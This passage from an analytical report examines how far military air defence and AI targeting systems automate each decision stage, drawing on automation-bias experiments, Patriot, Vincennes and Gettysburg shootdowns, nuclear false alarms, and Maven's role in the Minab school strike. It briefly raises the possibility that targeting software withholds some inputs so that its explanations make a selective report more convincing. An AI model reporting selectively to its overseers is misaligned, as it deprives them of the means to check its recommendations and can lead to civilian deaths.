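Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but in this experiment the plant developed a fault while the software kept working. An aid for managing faults could be expected to help in that situation. A closer test would have made the software suggest a wrong step or stop working halfway through a procedure.

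They also objected that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. An operator may know that a valve is critical without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more detached from the process as automation increased. Two further objections were that the study may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and that it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures because it did not measure routine performance.

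The objection about which part failed seems the strongest, but the study is still relevant to weapons. An air defence crew can face an airliner off its normal route while the software works correctly, or software that misidentifies an airliner on its normal route. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is relevant to the first case, where good automation may well help, but offers little reassurance about the second. Wickens and colleagues, who were defending a model several of them had helped create, accept that its application to complex real work is still an open question.

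### Cues, decoys and attention

Aids at the early stages can mislead people without recommending anything. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) cued people to the positions of targets hidden in terrain. The cues helped them find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected targets that had no cue. The cues highlighted targets without hiding anything else, yet people overlooked some of what was in view.

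An enemy can exploit this. War on the Rocks (2026) describes military exercises in which automated prioritization drew one side's strikes towards decoys while real threats moved freely. That side reportedly lost about half its forces. Few details are public, and an exercise has no comparison group without the software, so the losses cannot be attributed to automation alone. The exercises still illustrate how a mistake in prioritization can lead to a strike on the wrong object, even if every later step works properly.

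People can also miss data that is displayed to them. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, cite an earlier experiment by Durlach with a military map display. People noticed 79 percent of changes in icon position under normal conditions, but only 37 percent when a distraction, such as a closing window, occurred at the same time. A commander could therefore miss an enemy unit moving across the screen even when no filter hides it.

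Their own experiment shows how automating an early stage can help. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot on a simulated reconnaissance mission. They had to identify targets, direct the robot around obstacles, answer radio messages and watch for units that moved on a map. Software that recognized the drone's targets reduced their workload, improved their situation awareness and helped them notice more movements on the map. Workload fell further, and participants noticed even more movements, when the software took over only for people who were missing too many of them.

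Limited attention could explain both results. Software that takes over one task frees attention for others, while a cue that draws people towards one object makes them attend less to the rest. Whether early automation improves awareness therefore depends on what people do with the time it saves.

### Cadets, soldiers and AI advice

More recent experiments present the aid as AI, and several have used military participants. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Susceptibility to automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident, rather than simply falling as knowledge of AI increased.

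In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

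The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. After adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to a wrong answer that the algorithm had recommended, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The comparison was not a trial of training, so it cannot show whether West Point's teaching caused the difference. The academy may attract people who are harder to sway, and the cadets also did better in practice rounds, answering 77 percent correctly compared with 52 percent for the public.

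Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of rounds and the public in 45 percent. These percentages probably overstate people's distrust. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which an algorithm gave advice, whether or not it agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the algorithm agreed therefore seems to count as rejecting correct advice. If the algorithm was right in half of those rounds, and cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 200 of the 229 "rejections" may have been of this kind.

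The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of well-calibrated trust, and in real life a tested system does deserve more trust than an untested one. But the experimenters had randomized whether the advice was correct, so in this task a report of extensive testing did not indicate better advice. The way a system is described may therefore influence how often officers follow its advice, even if that advice is no better.

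An Australian experiment found no measurable influence from labels like those of object-recognition software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or passed a member of the patrol. The stranger might carry a rifle, for example, or a camera. Cadets could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels, which were correct in some cases and wrong in others.

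The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see themselves. This is one of the few experiments to isolate an aid that only helps people perceive the scene. It suggests that early automation has little influence on someone with a clear view and 20 seconds to watch. An officer looking at a grey shape on a thermal image, with a queue of other shapes waiting, might depend on the label much more. With 81 participants, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a small effect, which could be serious over thousands of decisions.

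*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of the recent military studies, involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a detailed replica of a real targeting system's interface. One of its researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for assuming it without evidence.

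This seriously challenges the claim that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But comparing software with human analysts shows only which source people trust more. If soldiers approved 90 percent of analysts' wrong proposals and 80 percent of the software's, they would be averse to the software and still approve most of its mistakes. To measure automation bias directly, researchers have to know which proposals are wrong and count how many of the wrong ones people accept.

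According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But a commenter on that page raised a problem that the experiment does not resolve: an analyst who can see the software's inputs still cannot tell whether it has withheld others. If it has, the extra detail could make a selective report more convincing.

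### Who determined the outcome?

Most of these experiments measured speed and accuracy rather than authority, but some of their results bear on it. If a recommendation leads a participant to choose wrongly when they would otherwise have chosen correctly, the participant has kept nominal authority but the software has determined the outcome. The results for wrong recommendations suggest that this happens even when people have the relevant facts in front of them, though how often varies a great deal with the task. It also isn't clear how many of the switches in the aircraft experiment the advice caused, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their minds.

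Most of the evidence on the early stages concerns software that adds something to the display. The battlefield map stayed in view beside the ranked list, the missile table still gave the decision times for every candidate, and the Australian cadets could watch the stranger's hands, so anyone who doubted the software had other information to consult. When people do well under these conditions, it shows that information automation can be fairly safe if they can check it.

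Filtering removes the information people would need to check the system's output. Experiments could measure how often people suspect that something is missing and look for it elsewhere, for example by radioing a patrol. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft experiment could not test this, because participants never had to act on their own when the adviser had missed something.

The older experiments are evidence about people rather than about current AI. An aid that was wrong in one case out of five is no guide to the accuracy of current targeting software, but people probably still check less when errors are rare. Current systems can also explain a recommendation or answer questions about it, unlike the dark circle on a printed table used in earlier work. The Israeli results suggest that such explanations affect approval, but do not yet show whether they help people tell good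 proposals from bad ones.

Almost all the experiments also test decisions one at a time, but software may have its greatest effect on the number of decisions. Shereshevsky argues this on theoretical grounds, using an example in which a human staff finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. At that rate, the system would propose 18,250 targets a year. Officers who distrusted it enough to refuse half would still approve more than 9,000 attacks, about 90 times as many as the human staff could have proposed.

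## What happened when air defence and missile warning systems automated assessment?

Participants in these experiments could usually see the data behind the computer's answer, but air defence crews often cannot. They watch symbols that stand for objects many miles away, and software has tracked and often labelled each object before anyone looks at it. Official inquiries have reconstructed several cases in which a crew then fired on the wrong aircraft. In missile warning centres, computers have produced false warnings of nuclear attack, and people have refused to believe them.

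### Patriot and its two modes

Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar finds and tracks objects, and its software classifies them by flight path and other features. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode (level 5), Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless an operator stops it. Computers do most of the sensing and classifying in both modes, so switching modes changes only the decision row of the automation profile.

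John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is far more likely. Its automatic mode is also nearly all or nothing, so operators have few chances to influence an engagement.

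When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for semi-automatic operation. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes an operator who switches to automatic mode as "trading control" with the computer rather than sharing it. After the war, the Army was very pleased with Patriot and, in Hawley's view, too willing to rely on automatic mode. He wrote the first version of the paper in 1992 as a warning to the Army.

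### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second jet began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They fired and killed both airmen aboard the jet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. Whoever set the criteria had in effect chosen a low threshold for classifying a target as a missile, long before the engagement.

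The crew's main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal triggers a coded reply from an aircraft. They sent the signal and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown a warning. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

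The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the sequence from classification to impact took three minutes.

According to the British account, the crew chose to launch, so this was consent, at level 5. But the software had already labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement let the crew fire at one in self-defence, so they had very little left to decide once they accepted the label. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew had followed those rules.

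The label also concealed how unlikely an enemy missile was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign and about 41,000 coalition sorties, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. It also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Suppose that IFF gets no reply from 10 percent of friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. If friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by 4,000 to 1, the odds that a silent object is friendly are

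$4000 \times 0.1 = 400$ to 1.

The object's flight path would have to be 400 times as likely for a missile as for an aircraft just to make the two equally probable. Criteria broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land cannot provide evidence that strong. The starting ratio of 400 to 1 is crude, since most sorties never headed towards a Patriot battery. But Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, writes in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area, so the odds against one were probably longer still.

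### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired, as a last chance to catch errors. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone acted.

It failed within two weeks when, as Hawley recounts, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the predicted position, found no ballistic missile there, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

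This launch required a human act that might formally count as consent, but the director had agreed only to get ready, and the system treated readiness as permission to fire. Only the standby setting kept a level 6 system from firing, so it protected the aircraft only while everyone remembered its purpose. No one selected the F/A-18 as a target. The battery fired at a false track, and the missile then went through the stages again by itself and found a real aircraft.

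An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, arguing there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A 2004 Washington Post article, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, reports that a military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

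The Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain that permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### What the crews' approval was worth

The general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army could not expect crews to stay alert under those conditions. Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. After 1991 the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in its crews. Training emphasized drills, and crews learned to carry out the steps of an engagement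 but not when to doubt the system's classification.

Military policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined the term. In practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By this standard, a battery nominally at level 5 could actually operate close to level 10.

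Hawley had predicted the trouble and may be inclined to see the shootdowns as confirmation, but the British inquiry also blamed the training, and the Defense Science Board also criticized a largely automatic protocol and operators who had learned to trust the software. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications and added more checks on the decision to fire. According to Hawley, the Army did not lengthen training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

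Neither Hawley nor the Board wanted to abolish the automatic mode. A crew facing dozens of ballistic missiles at once could not approve each shot in time. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or casualties. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements were mistakes.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a US Navy combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles. P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009) lists four modes for Aegis:

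- In semi-automatic mode, people judged when to shoot and at what.
- In "automatic special", people set priorities and the computer worked out how to meet them.
- In automatic mode, the system kept the crew informed but worked without them.
- In "casualty" mode, it did whatever would keep the ship from being hit.

The Vincennes was in semi-automatic mode, so people made the decision to fire.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Navy compared the ship's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft that climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian IFF code. Crew members reported a fighter descending and speeding up towards them. The error seems to have started when one of them read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had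 just left, which Iran's military also used.

During a gun battle with Iranian boats, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. A small readout showed its correct height, but the large displays did not, and an operator had to compare successive numbers to tell whether it was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

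The recordings show that the ship's data on height and IFF were right and the crew's reports were wrong. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data system alone. The failure was in the human part of the analysis stage, though a display that made an important fact hard to see contributed to it. Singer treats the case as one of a crew that trusted a computer too much, but the recordings fit that reading poorly.

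Fogarty's explanation was that crew members, once convinced that they faced an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Later research for the Navy found a milder version of this habit in ordinary threat assessment. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarize studies of sailors who averaged three and a half years of air defence experience at sea. The sailors first formed an idea of what an aircraft was, then checked it against 6 to 13 cues, starting with its origin and IFF code. When a cue did not fit, they fitted it into the idea they already had, with no sign that they switched to a different one. In about 36 percent of such cases, they offered an explanation for the mismatch.

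As a remedy, Liebhaber and Feher recommend partly automating the assessment, with a display that shows each aircraft's threat rating, the history of that rating and a full list of cues. Such a display would have shown the contrary evidence to an operator on the Vincennes who believed that the aircraft was diving. The threat ratings from Liebhaber and Feher's program correlated fairly well with those of experienced sailors (0.71).

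### False alarms of nuclear attack

Missile warning systems automate acquisition and analysis about as heavily as Patriot does, but their computers do not select a response or launch weapons. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks), the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber force showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no missiles, and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

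On 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed with no sensible pattern, different headquarters saw different things, and the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages that gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, and a faulty chip costing 46 cents had been replacing some of the zeros with twos, so a count of 000 could arrive as 002 or 200. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

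In both years the fault behind the NORAD alarms lay between the sensors and the screens, so anyone who checked the sensors directly had independent evidence. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had no such second source. The first responses to the NORAD alarms were also reversible, because bomber crews could shut down their engines.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had less information to work with. According to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation after its military shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on 1 September 1983. Just after midnight on 26 September, a satellite warning system called Oko reported an American missile launch, then four more.

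This time the fault was in the sensing, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Checking Oko's computers could not reveal the error, because they were correctly processing bad data. Independent ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch. Petrov relied mainly on background knowledge that Oko was new and unreliable, and that a country starting a nuclear war was unlikely to launch only five missiles. He reported a false alarm, but later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

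Petrov had no authority to launch anything or to forbid a launch. His job was to assess the warning and pass the result to superiors, who had little other information and little time, so he had great influence over the outcome. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had a formal right to refuse but almost nothing to base a refusal on.

### The Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. The ships had spent the night fighting off drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, who control much of Yemen. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for one of those missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

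Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), based on the Navy's redacted investigation, reports that the Gettysburg had tagged the jet and a second F/A-18 behind it as "unknown". IFF should have identified them, but it had been failing for weeks. Shukla counts an average of eleven faults a day in the week before, and five failures in the last five hours that nobody reported up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift, unaware of the fault, had also just come on duty.

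When an IFF system is broken, a missing reply gives no information about whether an aircraft is friendly. If friendly aircraft fail to answer 100 percent of the time, the odds in the earlier calculation stay at 4,000 to 1. The crew could not make that correction because they believed that IFF was working. The same fault may also have defeated a final safeguard. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the case, explains that the ship automatically sends an IFF signal before any missile launch and cannot fire at an aircraft that replies correctly. This check does not work if the reply never gets through.

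The jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was flying low at 300 knots, set up for landing. But the Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of slides from the briefing on that night's flights and believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. According to Shukla's timeline, the ship detected the two jets at 23:23 GMT and fired at the first a minute later. About 40 seconds after that, it fired a second missile, which passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

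The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior objects. The superior has a veto, as the human does at level 6, except that here the subordinate is also a person. The officer on watch for the group did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of firing, long after both missiles had hit or missed their targets.

Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. They also found that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak group cohesion and a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully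 enough. Strangely, it omits the IFF faults. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

### The cases compared

In all four shootdowns, the missile guided itself after launch, so action implementation was highly automated. The table gives the rest of each profile.

| Incident | Automation before launch | What the system reported | What people could check | Time to decide | Who acted |
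|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Sensing high; crew identified the aircraft; captain decided | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Height readout, IFF, radio calls | 3 min 40 s | Captain fired |
| NORAD, 1979 | Sensing and analysis high; decision level 1 | A massive attack | Raw sensor data | About 6 min to disprove | Officers rejected the alarm |
| NORAD, 1980 | Same as 1979 | Erratic numbers of missiles | Sensor data, other headquarters | Minutes | Officers rejected the alarm |
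| Petrov, 1983 | Same as NORAD | Five missiles | Background knowledge; radar only later | Minutes | Petrov reported a false alarm |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Sensing and analysis high; decision level 5 | An anti-radiation missile | IFF, which got no reply | About 1 min | Crew fired |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Sensing and analysis high; decision level 6, with launchers on standby | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Some contrary evidence, according to the Army board | Very short | Director readied launchers; Patriot fired |
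| Gettysburg, 2024 | Sensing high; analysis partly automated; captain decided | Unknown aircraft | Carrier's controllers; IFF, which was faulty | About 1 min | Captain fired |

People rejected the computer's report in the three cases where they had several minutes and some evidence independent of the faulty part of the system. The crews that accepted a wrong label or tag had about a minute or less and no such evidence readily available. The Vincennes crew was an exception, because it had correct data and more time than the other crews but still misidentified the aircraft.

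Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when they became famous because of how they ended. Suppose 100 crews see a false missile label, 95 hold their fire and five shoot. Investigators will write reports on the five that shot, and a reader might conclude that crews always trust the label. Hawley heard of several close calls with Patriot in 1991, but only as anecdotes. *Army of None* and similar books cover Petrov because the alarm was false, and an officer who dismissed a real attack would be remembered very differently.

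Studies of air defence tend to be biased towards cases in which someone fired at the wrong aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the airliners destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Crews can also fail to fire when they should. In 1987, a year before the Vincennes incident, the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not recognize an Iraqi aircraft as a threat, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 sailors. Making operators more sceptical of automated warnings could prevent mistaken shootdowns like that of the Tornado, but it could also lead crews to miss real attacks.

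Early reports may also blame the wrong system. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, suspicion first fell on Kuwaiti air defences. Later information pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

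## How much do AI targeting and planning systems automate at each stage?

Patriot and Aegis crews judged a few objects at a time, and inquiries later reconstructed what was on their screens. AI targeting software handles thousands of targets, and no armed force seems to have published a comparable account of its use in battle. Outsiders therefore rely on officials' speeches, anonymous sources, company statements and a few books. These sources cover the first two stages of an automation profile fairly well, but give far less detail about what the approving officer sees and how often that officer refuses approval.

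### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven, the best documented of these systems, began in April 2017 as a Pentagon attempt to search drone video automatically. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, describes an early demonstration in which software put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The software highlighted objects and left the rest of the video visible. Special forces in Somalia found the first version so useless that they disconnected it.

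The company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, which does much more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarizes a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, Anthropic's language model. Commanders can now ask for lists of things such as radar stations or senior enemy officers, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

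Producing a ranked list of targets is at level 2 or 3 of the ten-level scale, and naming the best-placed unit is at level 4. According to Stanley, a commander can choose a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. That step is at level 5 if the click also sends the order, and lower if it only opens a file for lawyers and planners. Public descriptions do not make clear which of these the click does.

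Officials and journalists also disagree about whether Maven nominates targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven with Claude suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs the campaign, said that the tools generate "points of interest" and do not select targets, according to dev.ua, another Ukrainian outlet. Both may be describing the same output, and software that puts an object on a ranked list for attack is nominating a target under either name. In 2022 an American corps used Maven to find likely Russian positions and passed up to 267 of them a day to Ukraine. Kraus explains that the corps also called these "points of interest", to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia.

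Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has also said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reports. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. Both statements are about nominal authority, and both could be true even if the officer making the decision read none of the files.

Maven's levels of automation would also stay the same if another company supplied its language model, though the economist Park's business tests suggest that a new model might rank the same targets differently. The Pentagon barred Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

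### How long people take to review a target

Nobody has published how long officers spent on each target in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how long each review took. Fifty officers working 12 hours each could have spent 36 minutes on every target, and staff may have prepared many of the files before the war.

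In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that took 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity. The new goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 soldiers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the US agency that adopted Project Maven, as saying that it could already make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Whitworth counted both "choosing and dismissing targets", and dismissing an empty field takes less thought than choosing a building to bomb, so the average is a poor guide to the decisions that matter most. One officer in Manson's book, however, describes a rapid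 "Accept. Accept. Accept." when agreeing with the algorithm.

Maven was about 60 percent accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures that Air Force Times repeats. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the figures do not separate missed objects from false alarms.

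Software can be worth using even when it is less accurate than a person. Suppose software that is 60% accurate examines 10,000 objects in the time an analyst who is 84% accurate examines 500. The software identifies 6,000 correctly and the analyst 420. But the software also gets 4,000 wrong, compared with the analyst's 80, so somebody has to find 50 times as many mistakes.

### The school in Minab

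On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The error started in the records. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database still listed the building as a naval facility. Staff reviewed it several times without updating the entry, and the satellite images in use were reportedly seven years old.

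Accounts of Maven's part in the Iran school strike have changed. Klare notes that officials told The New York Times in March 2026 that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agreed. Bloomberg later spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of the findings, Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

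*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. The headline goes too far, because the investigators also blamed the old intelligence itself and staff cuts, which had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

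These accounts are compatible. People failed to update a record, Maven turned the record into a recommendation, and staff treated the recommendation as if it had already been checked. An error at the information acquisition stage passed through all the later stages. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision, and he may well be right. But Semafor points out that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite photos had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A recent photo or the analyst's note might have saved the school, but an extra hour with the same file probably would not have.

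The Minab strike therefore complicates the argument about putting everything on one screen. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Fewer separate systems can mean fewer independent ways to catch a mistake. But at Minab the correction was in a separate system and never reached the people who needed it, and a fully connected Maven might have delivered it. Connecting sources helps if the software shows where they disagree, but does harm if the software settles the disagreement itself and displays only the version it chose. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

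### Lavender and the Gospel

Public knowledge of Israel's two best-known systems, the Gospel and Lavender, comes mostly from interviews during the first months of the war in Gaza. Airwars describes the Gospel as a platform that used machine learning to produce potential targets. Lavender identified people by their apparent links to Hamas, and at one stage had marked 37,000 of them. One Israeli intelligence source reported spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human". At that speed, reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours of work.

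*+972 Magazine*, which first reported on Lavender in 2024, also reported that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack.

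The two sides describe different automation profiles. If the magazine's sources are right, Lavender automated most of the analysis and nominated individuals, which puts it at level 4 on the decision scale. A person then decided in seconds, and other people carried out the attack. If the military is right, the software helped with analysis and the decision scale does not apply to it. A record of how many names analysts added or removed independently would help settle the question, but no such record is public.

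The 20 seconds and the 10 percent describe one period of one war, and neither figure should be taken to describe current practice. Little new information about the systems has emerged since. The main new evidence is about their users and comes from the large Israeli experiment that found no automation bias. The experiment does not refute the source who described the 20-second reviews, because its participants did not face a wartime queue of targets.

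### Avengers and Delta in Ukraine

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* describes the country's own system stage by stage. Delta, the armed forces' battlefield management system, includes an AI platform called Avengers. Avengers analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and recognizes 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time. Its training data come from five million labelled frames from combat missions, including images of tanks, infantry groups and drones. Other algorithms help set priorities and choose a weapon, and a person decides whether to attack.

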